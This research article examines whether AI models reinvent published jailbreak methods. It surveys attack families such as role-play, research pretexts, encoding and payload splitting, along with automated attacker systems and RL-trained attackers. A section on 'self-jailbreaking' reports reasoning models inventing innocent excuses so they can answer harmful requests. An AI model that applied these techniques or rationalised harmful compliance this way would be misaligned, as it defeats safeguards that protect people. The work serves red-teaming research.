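# Do capable AI models reinvent published jailbreak methods without being shown them?

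## What are the published jailbreak methods, and what would count as reinventing one?

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce output its developer trained it to refuse. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late November 2022, and users found several jailbreaks that same day. The forum post *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day* collected them. Many shared an idea, such as asking the model to play a character or putting the request in a story. An attack family is an idea like these, which can be worded in many ways.

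Language models can write jailbreaks too. Red teams, who attack a system on purpose to find its weaknesses, use models for this to save human labour. When such a model produces a role-play jailbreak, it may have worked out the method independently or learned it from training data such as Reddit posts, and the attack looks much the same either way.

The difference affects what someone who finds a new jailbreak should do with it. They can publish it, keep it secret, or practise coordinated disclosure, which means telling the developer first and publishing after a fix or an agreed delay. Secrecy is more useful when the rediscovery rate (the chance per unit of time that someone else independently finds the same undisclosed weakness) is low, and when the uplift from publication (how much better attackers do with published methods than without them) is large. If capable models reinvent the methods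 anyway, the rediscovery rate is higher and the uplift is smaller, so secrecy is less useful.

### How refusals arise and how a test scores an attack

A language model first learns to continue text, including harmful text, and learns to refuse requests only in a later stage of training. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic carried out this later stage. Anthropic hired 324 crowdworkers to talk to a chat model and try to make it misbehave. At each turn, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. Anthropic used these choices to train a second model, the preference model, to give harmful replies low scores. It then used reinforcement learning to adjust the chat model until its replies scored well. The chat model learns to refuse harmful requests because refusals score well.

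This procedure does not necessarily erase what the model knows. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024) cites earlier work on a related training method, in which the model kept its toxic knowledge after training and the right intervention brought it back out. Jailbreaks are another way to elicit knowledge that the model retains.

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives an exact definition of a jailbreak. The attacker starts with a prompt P that asks for something the model refuses, then submits a modified prompt P′. The attack succeeds if the model's response to P′ is an on-topic answer to P. The attacker can only chat with the model, and cannot see its weights or training data or edit its standing instructions. Each outcome is labeled as refused, answered or unclear, regardless of whether the answer is accurate.

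An automated test needs an attacker model that writes the attacks, a target model, and a judge, either a model or a person, that scores the results. The attacker receives a harmful request and tries to get the target to answer it. It writes a message, the target replies, and the judge scores the reply. In most designs, the reply or the score then goes back to the attacker, which tries again until it succeeds or runs out of attempts. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 129 papers, treats this process as a search through a space of possible prompts, with a goal and some operation for getting from one prompt to the next.

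The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests for which the attack succeeds. Some studies, as Lin and colleagues note, judge success by checking replies for stock phrases of apology, while others ask a language model whether the target complied. Neither method is very reliable. Ball and colleagues' model judges put the success rate of payload splitting (defined below) at about 85% against Qwen 14B, but when the researchers read the replies, they found that the target had often just repeated the harmful question. Human raters also disagree. When Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers re-rate a sample of attacks, agreement among the raters, including the original attacker, was 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and it rose only to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. A claim that a model has reinvented a working method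 therefore depends on a judgment of success that may have been too generous.

### Seven families and when they became public

A model can recall only what someone had written down before its training data ended, so the tests in later sections rely heavily on dates. Each date below is the latest that the method could have first appeared, because someone may well have posted the same idea earlier in a place nobody archived.

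In a role-play jailbreak, the attacker asks the model to answer as a character who does not share its rules. The best-known example is DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", a persona that a college student posted on Reddit in December 2022, according to The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023). Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT DAN 5.0 Jailbreak* dates the first guide to 15 December and credits a different user. Role-play attacks predate DAN, whoever created it. Before ChatGPT's public release, Ganguli and colleagues reported "roleplay attacks" on Anthropic's models, in which staff asked a model to act as a malevolent character.

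Fictional and hypothetical framing puts the request inside an invented situation, such as a novel, poem, play or thought experiment. The release-day round-up includes fiction, verse and acting, so the family dates to ChatGPT's first days at the latest. It is hard to separate from role-play, and *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025), which builds a taxonomy from the literature and a classroom attack exercise, puts the two under one heading.

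An authority or research pretext makes a request seem to come from a respectable person or serve a respectable purpose. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) gives "for educational purposes" and "for research" as typical forms. The release-day round-up also has early examples, in which users claimed to be testing language models or helping to make them safer.

Encoding and obfuscation put the request in a form that the target can still read but that its safety training probably never covered, such as a cipher, a rare language, deliberate misspelling, or Base64, a standard way to write data as ordinary characters. *classifying chatgpt exploits*, a blog post of 14 December 2022, includes Base64 and a simple letter-substitution cipher among its examples. Wei and colleagues published a systematic study of Base64 in July 2023.

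The same blog post describes gradual escalation, under the name "boiling the frog". The attacker starts with something harmless and changes it step by step over several turns. Researchers now usually call this method Crescendo, after a paper that Russinovich and colleagues posted in April 2024, more than a year after the blog post.

Payload splitting divides a request into pieces that look innocent separately and has the target put them together. *Exploiting Programmatic Behavior of LLMs* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 11 February 2023) took the idea from malware writers, who break a malicious program into parts so that no single part sets off a defence. Wei and colleagues record a second name for the method, "token smuggling", so it may also have circulated informally.

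Optimised token strings are the one family that no person composes. A token is the unit of text a model reads, roughly a short word or part of one. A program swaps tokens in and out of a string attached to the request and keeps the changes that make compliance more likely. *Breaking to Build* (2025), a review of prompt-based attacks, calls the result an adversarial suffix. It usually looks like gibberish to a human reader. The standard method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, comes from a 2023 paper by Zou and colleagues. It needs access to a model's weights, but the strings often work on other models too. The general technique is older. Ganguli and colleagues mention a large body of earlier work on learning unintelligible inputs that make language systems fail.

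Five of the seven families were public by the middle of December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and all seven were public by the end of 2023. Two of the five became public through a blog post well before the papers that researchers now cite for them. Anyone who dates a method by its well-known paper will credit models with inventing methods that could have been in their training data.

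There are published methods beyond these seven. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) describes a public contest that drew more than 600,000 attack prompts. The organisers sorted these, together with methods from the literature, into 29 techniques.

### A family outlives its prompts

Jailbreak prompts often stop working soon after they appear, but modified versions may still work. *testing ways to bypass chatgpt's safety features* reported on 5 December 2022 that a request to switch ChatGPT into another "mode" had worked the day before and no longer did, while a longer request built on the same idea still worked. According to The Washington Post, users found within days that the original DAN prompt had stopped working, and they reworded it until it worked again, through versions 2.0 and 3.0 up to 5.0. After Kang and colleagues told OpenAI about their attacks, the company blocked many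 of the specific prompts, but modified versions still worked.

For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023. They tested 55 of them on the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released on 6 November 2023, and about 71% of the 55 had a success rate below 0.1. When they changed one word in ten in the most effective prompts, the success rate rose from 0.477 to 0.857, so OpenAI's safeguard was evidently better at detecting the prompts' wording than the idea behind them.

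Reinventing a family of jailbreaks and reinventing a specific prompt need separate standards. The average jailbreak prompt in Shen and colleagues' collection was 555 tokens long. No model will produce the same 555 tokens by chance, so an attacker that produces something close to the DAN text has almost certainly seen it. But an attacker could easily come up with a one-line idea like "Pretend to be someone who would answer" on its own. A model may therefore reinvent a family without ever reinventing a published prompt, and it doesn't need to reproduce those prompts because they soon stop working.

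A match is also less impressive when the family of methods is defined broadly. In Giarrusso and colleagues' exercise, 48 master's students had two hours each to attack an Italian language model, and 51% of the 1,364 conversations used impersonation or fictional scenarios. Matching such a common category is not demanding for a capable model. Finding payload splitting would be more informative, because having the target reassemble the parts is a less obvious step.

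Then someone has to decide which family an attack belongs to, and language models have not done this reliably. GPT-4 agreed with the HackAPrompt organisers' labels about 75% of the time. GPT-5 did far worse on a harder version of the task, in which Giarrusso and colleagues showed it successful multi-turn attacks and asked it to name the techniques. It identified 22% of the families that human annotators had marked, and 26% when it was given the taxonomy. Newer models may do better, but a study that uses a model to judge whether an attacker rediscovered a technique such as role-play ought to check a sample by hand.

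A reasonable standard for reinventing a family is that the attack fits a definition written before the run, it works on the target according to a judge that has been checked for accuracy, and the attacker had not already encountered the method as a jailbreak. The last condition is by far the hardest to establish.

### Four routes of exposure

Exposure is any route by which an attacker has met a published method, and there are four.

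One source of existing methods is the attacker's prompt. On ChatGPT's release day, a user asked it to propose ways round a model's safeguards and included several existing ones as examples, so ChatGPT had not invented the genre, whatever it proposed. Another source is web search, since an attacker with a browser can find a paper in the middle of a run and apply it two messages later.

Fine-tuning data, the smaller set of examples on which a developer or researcher trains an existing model further, is an easily overlooked way for a model to see jailbreaks. Some attackers learn from collections of jailbreaks, and large ones are public. Ganguli and colleagues released 38,961 attacks, and the HackAPrompt organisers released their contest data. Ordinary safety training can also expose a model to jailbreaks. Wei and colleagues point out that developers have updated their models against known jailbreaks.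 If they do this by training on examples, a model that learns to refuse DAN also learns what DAN is. The last route is pretraining data, the huge mass of text from which the model first learned language. DAN was on Reddit and in a national newspaper, and a later section covers how much text of this kind the training corpora hold.

A result suffers from contamination when exposure through either kind of training data makes recall look like invention. In a clean-room test, the attacker cannot have encountered the method it is credited with reinventing. All four routes of exposure to that method must be closed, and someone must be able to show that they were.

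### Four ways to arrive at a known method

In the simplest case, recall, the attacker reproduces a published method from its training data or from a source it found during the run. Most people who used DAN in early 2023 did this by copying it from a forum.

Recombination joins known parts into an arrangement the attacker has not seen. DAN seems to have begun this way. Its author told Business Insider that he got the idea while scrolling through a forum full of other users' "evil" versions of ChatGPT, and that he wanted a neutral one. Recombination is also normal practice among attackers. Most of the students' conversations in Giarrusso and colleagues' data had more than one technique label, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* hypothesizes that techniques a model resists one at a time can succeed together. An attacker that combines two published families should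 be credited with inventing, at most, the combination.

Derivation means working out a method from general knowledge and feedback, without having encountered it as a jailbreak. Kang and colleagues are a good human example. They observed that a model that follows instructions well behaves somewhat like a computer running programs, so they went through the standard attacks on programs to see which would carry over. They found that obfuscation, splitting and virtualization did. Virtualization is their name for fictional framing, by analogy with a program running inside a simulated machine. Each prompt took them fewer than ten attempts. In a smaller case, from the HackAPrompt contest, one team could get ChatGPT to output the required phrase but not to stop there. Because the model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, they padded the input until there was room for only a five-token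 reply.

Both examples drew on earlier ideas. Kang and colleagues already knew payload splitting from malware and had to work out how to apply it to language models. A model that has read about malware, confidence tricks and interrogation can draw on the same ideas, so the definition of derivation excludes only cases where the model already knew the method *as a jailbreak*. Critics can fairly say that this leaves many cases that are hard to classify as either derivation or recombination.

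Blind search requires no understanding. An attacker or a program varies the input and keeps whatever scores better. Greedy Coordinate Gradient is close to pure blind search. It uses the model's own gradients to guide its changes but ignores meaning, and its unreadable output shows that nobody reasoned about the words. Lin and colleagues observe that automated search scales well but its results often lack diversity.

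The four ways predict different things about a run:

| Way of arriving | First attempts | Effect of feedback from the target | In a clean-room test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | A known family at once, perhaps with its published name or wording | Small: the attacker chooses among methods it already has | The method disappears |
| Recombination | Familiar parts in an unfamiliar arrangement | Shows which parts work together | The combination disappears along with any part the attacker never met |
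| Derivation | A plan that follows from the target's behaviour or from another field | Corrects the plan, often within a few attempts | The method survives |
| Blind search | Mostly failures, with no visible plan | Nearly everything depends on it | The method survives if the attacker gets enough attempts |

These are tendencies, and a real run can mix them. An attacker might recall role-play, fail with it, and then search blindly over wordings. Recall and derivation are especially hard to tell apart, because a strong model could derive role-play before sending its first message, and that attempt would look just like a remembered one. The first two columns help little here, so distinguishing the two depends mainly on the clean-room test.

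The claim that a model was "never shown" an attack method covers the model's whole history. Saying that the method was "not in the prompt" rules out only one of the four ways the model could have seen it, and the easiest one to check. An experimenter can read the prompt, and can turn off web search or go through the logs. But the developer usually holds the fine-tuning and pretraining data, and may not know everything in them either.

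Suppose a tester in 2026 gives a model no list of methods and no browser, and the model opens with gradual escalation. The tester has learned that the model can use this method without being given it in the prompt, which matters because a malicious user wouldn't need to supply it either. But the model may have learned the method in training rather than reinvented it. The method had been on a public blog since December 2022, and if the attacker is a commercial safety-trained model, its developer may have trained it on examples of gradual escalation.

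## Do models use the known methods when nobody lists them in the prompt?

A model may have been trained on descriptions of role-play jailbreaks and still not use them until someone mentions them. An experimenter can test this by deleting the list of methods from the attacker's prompt and running the attack again. The list helped if the attacker does worse without it. If the attacker does just as well, a malicious user needs to know only that jailbreaks exist.

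*Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026), the best-known recent study of models as attackers, comes close to running this test. In it, four reasoning models tried to jailbreak nine target models. Reasoning models work through a problem in a scratchpad before they answer, and the targets could not see the attackers' scratchpads.

### Four attackers, nine targets and 70 requests

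The attackers were DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B. The targets included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek-V3. The researchers had another model, Grok 3, generate 70 harmful requests in seven categories, such as cybercrime and poison, and checked them by hand. Each request went into the attacker's system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins), so the target never received it in its original form. Every conversation opened with "Hi!" and ran for ten turns without human help. Three judge models scored each reply from 0 to 5, where 5 meant detailed guidance that a layperson could follow. On a sample of 100 replies, their average scores agreed closely with the researchers' own.

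Hagendorff and colleagues report an overall success rate of 97.14%, meaning that for 68 of the 70 requests, at least one reply in the whole experiment got the top score. Each request had 360 chances, across four attackers, nine targets and ten turns, so the rate shouldn't be read as the chance that an attack works.

Success varied widely between attackers. DeepSeek-R1 got a reply with the top score of 5 from at least one target on 90% of the 70 requests, Grok 3 Mini on 87.14%, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71.43%, and Qwen3 235B on 12.86%. Among the targets, Claude 4 Sonnet gave a top-scoring reply to only two of the requests, and DeepSeek-V3 to 63. Even for cybercrime, where the attackers did best, only 7.89% of individual replies got a 5.

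The conversations did make a difference, though. When the researchers sent the requests directly to the targets, even DeepSeek-V3, the worst on this measure, gave a top-scoring answer to only about 4% of them.

Two research assistants read a sample of conversations and drew up categories for the methods the attackers used. Gemini 2.5 Flash added one more category and then labelled the attackers' messages. Flattery or rapport-building appeared in 84.75% of messages, an educational or research framing in 68.56%, and a hypothetical situation in 65.67%. The last two are known methods, the research pretext and fictional framing. Gemini labelled each message without the rest of the conversation, so these figures miss gradual escalation, which Hagendorff and colleagues nevertheless list among the attackers' main techniques.

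### What the prompt had already suggested

The system prompt helped the four models arrive at the published families. It suggested persuasive strategies, explained that the attack would run over several turns, and told the attacker how to handle refusals. The researchers had refined the prompt through extensive pretesting. They report that the strategies they observed largely matched the ones they had suggested, "showing little additional creativity". The percentages therefore mostly measure which suggestions the models took up. Outsiders can't tell exactly which categories the prompt named, because the researchers share the prompt only on request.

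Hagendorff and colleagues also tried a system prompt that only briefly told the attacker to jailbreak the target. With that prompt, the attacker did not appear able to succeed. This is hard to reconcile with their argument that reasoning models make complex prompt instructions unnecessary, and on its face it suggests that the attackers needed a list of methods.

However, an attacker that receives only a brief order lacks more than the strategies. It also gets no advice about pacing, handling refusals or keeping its plan to itself. Even with the full prompt, including the strategies, Qwen3 235B failed on 61 of the 70 requests. It often described its tactics to the target, although the prompt told it not to, and sometimes it mistook its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. An attacker with a brief order could fail in the same ways even if it knew every family of jailbreak methods. A cleaner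 test would delete only the strategies and keep the practical advice.

The second control run replaced the reasoning attacker with DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason before it answers. It received the same system prompt, and only 4 of 900 target replies got the top score. The researchers conclude that reasoning is essential. The comparison with DeepSeek-R1 is useful because DeepSeek built R1 and V3 on the same base model. Their pretraining data presumably included much the same material about jailbreaks, so most of the gap between them should come from how well each can use a suggestion.

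The evidence for the general claim about reasoning is weaker than "4 of 900" suggests. The 900 replies correspond to only ten requests, so V3's four successes could cover as many as four requests out of ten, while Qwen3 235B, a reasoning model, managed nine out of 70. The replies to V3 were also more harmful on average than the replies to Qwen3 235B, at 0.885 against 0.55. Reasoning clearly wasn't enough to make Qwen3 an effective attacker, and the results of a single non-reasoning attacker are weak evidence that all of them would fail.

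In 44.42% of messages, the attacking models buried the request in dense technical language, a habit that may be their own. Hagendorff and colleagues say the models did this inadvertently, and note that *InfoFlood*, a June 2025 paper, found that excessive complexity can get past safety filters. DeepSeek released R1 months before that paper, so R1 can't have learned the method from it. R1 may have learned it from another source, or it may simply write that way.

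All four attackers date from 2025. The brief order's failure is good evidence about them but weak evidence about current models, which are much more capable.

### An attacker that starts with an empty library

*AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an older system that works without a list. Its attacker collects its own strategies in a library that starts out empty. In the first stage, the warm-up, the attacker receives a harmful request and an instruction to write a jailbreak using any strategy it can imagine. The usual cycle of attempts follows, and the system records each attempt as (P, R, S), which stands for the attack prompt, the target's reply and the score.

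The system then looks for strategies in these records:

1. It draws two records at random, (Pᵢ, Rᵢ, Sᵢ) and (Pⱼ, Rⱼ, Sⱼ).
2. If Sⱼ is higher than Sᵢ, it assumes that Pⱼ contains something useful that Pᵢ lacks.
3. Another model, the summariser, compares the two prompts and writes a name and a definition for the difference.
4. The library stores the result with the gain, Sⱼ − Sᵢ, and files it under an embedding of Rᵢ. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so similar texts have similar embeddings.

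When a target later gives a reply that resembles Rᵢ, the system finds the 2k entries with the most similar embeddings and passes the k with the largest gains to the attacker. If the library holds only strategies that have failed, the system instructs the attacker to avoid them and devise new ones.

AutoDAN-Turbo reached an attack success rate of 88.5% against a late-2023 version of GPT-4, and 93.4% once the researchers added seven human-designed strategies. So with feedback and many attempts, an attacker could do well against a model from that period without a list. This is consistent with the failure of the brief order, because the reasoning models had only ten turns with a target and no feedback from a scorer.

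Liu and colleagues say that the system discovers strategies "from scratch". This is true in that the prompt didn't supply any, but the models may have learned some in training. When the paper was posted in October 2024, DAN had been public for almost two years, and both the attacker and the summariser were language models trained on large amounts of text. The paper's main example, "Expert Testimony & User Experience Combo", supports a request with an expert's endorsement and testimonials from ordinary users. It adds a standard advertising device to an authority pretext, so it looks like a recombination of existing techniques.

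The system may also look more inventive than it is because of how it extracts strategies. The paper defines a strategy as any added text that raises the score, so the attacker need not have had a plan. The summariser supplies a name and definition afterwards, and a lucky rewording from blind search can enter the library this way. If the two records concern different requests, the score may have risen only because the second request was easier. The summariser is also given the existing categories and told not to duplicate them, which makes it more likely to give an old idea a new name. The number of named strategies is therefore a poor measure of how many distinct methods the attacker found.

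### What other attackers are told

AutoDAN-Turbo is unusual in starting with no methods, whereas many published attackers receive theirs from the people who built them. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (Tan, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example, JSB, whose attacker is given written directives for role-play, obfuscation, authority and payload splitting, four of the seven families. JSB runs several attacks in parallel, each with its own directive, and when one stalls it switches to another. JSB therefore can't show whether a model would think of payload splitting by itself, and the researchers acknowledge that a fixed set of strategies may limit the discovery of new ones.

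With ten queries per request, JSB averaged 84.4% across five open-weight targets, against 59.6% for AutoDAN-Turbo. The gap can't be credited to the list alone, because JSB's attacker also gets better feedback from its judge, including whether each reply was relevant, specific and complete.

It is less clear whether PAIR gives its attacker any known methods. In PAIR, a widely used 2023 method by Chao and colleagues, an attacker repeatedly rewrites a prompt in response to the target's replies. According to the AutoDAN-Turbo paper, PAIR gives its attacker no explicit jailbreak knowledge. But *STAR*, by a different team (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), describes PAIR's approach as inspired by social engineering, which suggests at least a hint. Both papers compare PAIR with their own systems, and PAIR's actual prompts would be better evidence than either description.

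Some systems give the attacker a starting point rather than a full list of methods. *AgenticRed* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5 to write entire attack programs, which then direct a smaller model in attacking the target. GPT-5 receives two existing systems to build on, some structural guidance, and functions for querying the target and the judge. Anthropic announced Anvil, an automated red-teaming system, in November 2026. Researchers can choose to give Anvil starting strategies, such as splitting a request over several turns or asking in a foreign language, according to a report on the announcement by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 (*Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞*, 2026).

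In the table below, "supplied" means people gave the attacker specific methods, "hinted" means they gave it related material to build on, and "absent" means they gave it neither.

| Attacker | What it receives about methods | Strategies | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR (2023) | Feedback on each attempt, and possibly a social-engineering approach | Absent or hinted | Liu and colleagues (2024); Liu and colleagues (2026) |
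| Rainbow Teaming (2024) | Eight strategies, such as emotional manipulation and wordplay | Supplied | Liu and colleagues (2024) |
| PAP (2024) | 40 persuasion schemes collected by people | Supplied | Liu and colleagues (2024) |
| GOAT (2024) | Strategies set out in its instructions | Supplied | Hagendorff and colleagues |
| AutoDAN-Turbo (2024), at warm-up | An instruction to use any strategy it can imagine | Absent | Liu and colleagues (2024) |
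| The four reasoning models (2026) | Suggested strategies, with advice on turns and refusals | Supplied | Hagendorff and colleagues |
| STAR (2026), when collecting its first strategies | A request for jailbreaking strategies | Absent | Liu and colleagues (2026) |
| AgenticRed (2026) | Two existing attack systems and structural guidance | Hinted | Yuan and colleagues |
| JSB (2026) | Directives for four families | Supplied | Tan and colleagues |
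| Anvil (2026) | Starting strategies, if researchers provide them | Varies | 智东西 |

When a "supplied" attacker uses role-play, this shows only that it can follow a suggestion. The few systems without a list are more informative, but their instructions usually include a clue, such as the word "jailbreak" or something close to it. That word comes from the same forums and papers as the methods, so a model trained on them is likely to associate it with role-play.

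### A narrow repertoire

STAR is the clearest example of a model naming known jailbreak methods without being given a list. The researchers asked a language model for the 100 strategies their system needed to start from, and the examples they show include role-playing and code simulation, both of which are known methods. The obvious explanation is that the model recalled them.

Liu and colleagues (2026), who presented STAR at ICLR, mainly criticize earlier attackers for converging on a few well-known patterns, such as role-play. They call this "strategy collapse" and attribute it to a tension between exploring and exploiting, because an attacker that finds an effective strategy keeps using it. To measure the problem, they took 500 strategies each from AutoDAN-Turbo and STAR and computed the average distance between the embeddings of every pair. AutoDAN-Turbo averaged 0.315 and STAR averaged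 0.513, where higher means more varied.

This supports the complaint, with some reservations. The gap nearly disappears on other measures, such as the Simpson index, which reflects how evenly the strategies spread over clusters (0.947 against 0.955). The strategy comparison also included only one rival, AutoDAN-Turbo, so the evidence that automated attackers in general behave this way is weaker than the name "strategy collapse" suggests.

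A smaller test in the same paper is more relevant to recall. The researchers asked Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, for jailbreaking strategies without giving it a target or a score. The average distance between its answers was 0.160, less than half the 0.346 for the original pool of 100. The model can't have been over-using strategies that worked, because it had received no feedback. Either it knew few strategies or it kept giving its most likely answer. The second explanation is plausible because the original pool also came from a language model, and the researchers had asked for 100 *different* strategies. A model's first few answers can therefore understate what it knows.

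Yuan and colleagues found that GPT-5, a much stronger model, also used a narrow range of methods. In each generation, GPT-5 writes several attack programs, and their system adds the best one to an archive that GPT-5 sees when it writes the next batch. Over ten generations against the open-weight model Llama-2-7B, attack templates appeared ten times, as did genetic operators, which splice successful prompts together or alter them at random. Refusal suppression, which forbids the target its usual phrases for declining, appeared eight times. Yuan and colleagues attribute the repetition to GPT-5's training on the red-teaming literature, and they worry that it stops the system from finding new attacks.

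The same paper describes these strategies as "emergent", with "zero manual programming". Both descriptions can be true. Nobody typed refusal suppression into the system, but it was already in the literature, and GPT-5 had probably been trained on text about it. According to the paper, the best program began with instructions drawn from that literature. The system recalled known methods and then engineered them capably. The resulting program reached 100% against GPT-5.1, compared with 15.5% for AutoDAN-Turbo, so familiar ideas can still be very effective when a good program applies them.

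GPT-5 did need help with the engineering. When the researchers removed the stronger of the two starting systems from the archive, progress stopped after the second generation. GPT-5 could still recall the literature and query the target and the judge, but it no longer had a worked example of how to use the judge's feedback to improve an attack.

STAR also tested coming up with a strategy separately from carrying it out. In one test, the researchers asked GPT-4-Turbo for strategies and passed them to a model they had trained to turn strategies into jailbreak prompts. The attack success rate against Llama-2-7B was 76%, about the same as with STAR's own strategies (75%). In another test, they kept STAR's strategies but replaced the trained model with an untrained one, and the rate fell from 77% to 30%. Showing the untrained model some successful examples raised the rate only to 41%. Coming up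 with a usable strategy was apparently easier than carrying it out, at least against this old and fairly small target. This fits with the earlier study, in which Qwen3 235B was given the strategies but handled the conversation badly.

### Excuses that nobody asked for

Every model discussed so far was at least told to attack. *Self-Jailbreaking*, another ICLR 2026 paper, describes something similar without that instruction, in open-weight reasoning models further trained on harmless mathematics or programming problems. When such a model receives a harmful request, it may invent an innocent reason for it. For instance, when asked for a plan to steal shoppers' credit card details, one model reasoned that the user could be a security professional testing a shop's defences, though the user had not suggested this. The model then used this excuse to justify answering.

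The paper reports this behaviour in several models, including distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 (smaller models trained on R1's outputs), Phi-4-mini-reasoning and Nemotron. The models could recognise the requests as harmful. After the maths or programming training they were more compliant in general, and once a model had produced an excuse in its reasoning, it appeared to perceive the request as less harmful. Adding a small amount of safety reasoning data to the training was enough to keep the models aligned.

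The invented excuse is the same as the research pretext, except that the target model supplies it. This makes it less likely that the model is simply recalling a jailbreak, because it has no one to fool and nothing in the situation mentions jailbreaks. It could have learned the excuse from human writing, where many people justify doubtful things by assuming good intentions.

The finding still doesn't clearly show that the models derived the pretext themselves. Developers train models to take context into account, and a security professional is a common example of a user with a good reason to ask about attacks. The models may have picked up that example in safety training and applied it where it didn't belong. Also, thinking of a reason to comply is easier than choosing one that will persuade someone else. The finding makes it more plausible that a model could come up with the research pretext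 without having read about jailbreaks, but it doesn't do the same for payload splitting or encoding.

### Anvil and the human testers

Anvil is a more recent test with much stronger models. *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (Skye and Eam, 2026) describes it as a system that uses Claude, Anthropic's model, to search for jailbreaks autonomously and design better safeguards. Anvil runs many independent Claude sessions in parallel. Each session attacks the target and its safety classifiers (separate models that check for dangerous content) and adjusts its messages based on the replies.

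Anthropic compared Anvil with people who had attacked the same biosecurity safeguards for a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for the weaknesses they find. The comparison used eight test questions and three generations of classifiers. 智东西 reports that Anvil found a more severe jailbreak than the human testers in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other.

Anthropic sampled attacks by humans and by Anvil, and Claude sorted them into 54 strategies. Anvil used 30 of the 48 human strategies, plus six that no human attack in the sample used. Anvil had a higher average score than the humans on 21 of the 30 shared strategies. The six strategies unique to Anvil had a median score of 0.65, against 0.38 for the 18 unique to the humans.

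This large overlap could reflect recall rather than rediscovery, because the human testers may have learned many of their strategies from the same forums and papers that Claude was trained on. Those strategies were also not necessarily published ones. The counts depend on how broadly Claude drew its categories, and models have been unreliable at this kind of sorting. Some of the 18 human-only strategies might have appeared in a larger sample of Anvil's attacks.

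In separate cybersecurity tests, Anvil relied mainly on splitting a forbidden task into harmless-looking parts (payload splitting) and on rewording or translating a request until the classifier let it through. More than 84% of sessions contained at least five such probing attempts in a row. Both tactics closely resemble the report's examples of starting strategies that researchers can provide. If researchers provided them in these tests, Anvil followed suggestions, as the four reasoning models did. Otherwise, a current model chose payload splitting unprompted, which would be the most interesting result in this group of studies because payload splitting is less obvious than role-play. Anthropic could find out by running Anvil with and without the starting strategies and comparing the attacks.

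Other results suggest that Anvil's success depends heavily on the underlying model and its tools. It generally succeeded more often when it ran on a stronger Claude model. It completed 118 of 124 cybersecurity tasks, while Anthropic's previous best system completed 75 on a similar budget. The older system could back up and retry a conversation, but it had no tools for probing the classifier's scores or exploring complex strategies. Someone who just tells a chatbot to jailbreak another model has none of these tools. The chatbot's own safeguards would probably also get in the way. When Anthropic left the attacking model's safeguards on, they blocked up to 97% of Anvil's sessions, mostly at the first request.

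## What do attackers learn when they are rewarded only for success?

Anvil and AutoDAN-Turbo improve their attacks from one attempt to the next without changing the language models they use. Reinforcement learning trains the attacking model itself. After the judge scores a batch of attacks, a training program adjusts the attacker's weights to make prompts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The cycle repeats, often for hundreds of steps.

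Rewarding an attacker only for success is a natural test of reinvention because nobody has to teach it a strategy. If it ends up using role-play, it does so because role-play earned reward. But the attacker starts as a pretrained language model, and its training data may have included descriptions of role-play. In that case, the reward may only have taught it which known method to use.

### How reward changes an attacker

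Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak-R1*, write the goal of training in a standard form. For each harmful request, the attacker should maximise

E[R] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

R is the reward that a prompt earns. π gives the attacker's current probability of writing each possible prompt, and π₀ gives the same probabilities for the model it started from. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π₀, and β sets the price of moving. By a well-known result, the best possible attacker under this goal writes each prompt y with a probability proportional to

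π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

Reward therefore multiplies the probabilities that the starting model already had. A prompt that the starting model could never write stays impossible whatever its reward, but an unlikely prompt can become very likely. Guo and colleagues set β to 0.04 in the last stage of training. At that value, one extra point of reward multiplies a prompt's odds by e²⁵, or about 70 billion, if training reaches the optimum.

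An attacker rewarded only for success has to write a successful prompt during training before it gets any reward, which researchers call the sparse-reward problem. Group relative policy optimization, a common training method, has the attacker write a group of prompts for the same request and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the target refuses every prompt in the group, they all get the same score and the attacker learns nothing. If one prompt in 10,000 would succeed, a group of 64 has only about a 0.6% chance of containing a success. Prior knowledge of jailbreaks should help, because a model that already tends to write role-play prompts will find a successful one sooner.

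### Finding a first success

Guo and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning has trouble finding effective attacks without prior jailbreak knowledge, so they first trained their attacker by imitation. They selected 2,000 varied prompts from WildTeaming, a collection based on tactics that real users had tried. They had the attacker, a small open-weight model called Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, write its own attacks imitating these prompts, then fine-tuned it on the results. A warm-up stage then rewarded prompts for sticking to the request and for differing from one another. In the final stage, the attacker was also rewarded for successful jailbreaks. It trained against versions of the target that the researchers had deliberately made less safe, starting with the least safe.

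Another version, Jailbreak-R1-Zero, skipped the imitation but was otherwise trained the same way. It still averaged a success rate of about 56% across eight targets, compared with 65% for the full version and 52% for AutoDAN-Turbo. Its attacks were less varied than the full version's, with an average diversity score of about 0.86 against 0.98. Imitation evidently made the attacks more varied and effective, but the attacker could start learning without it.

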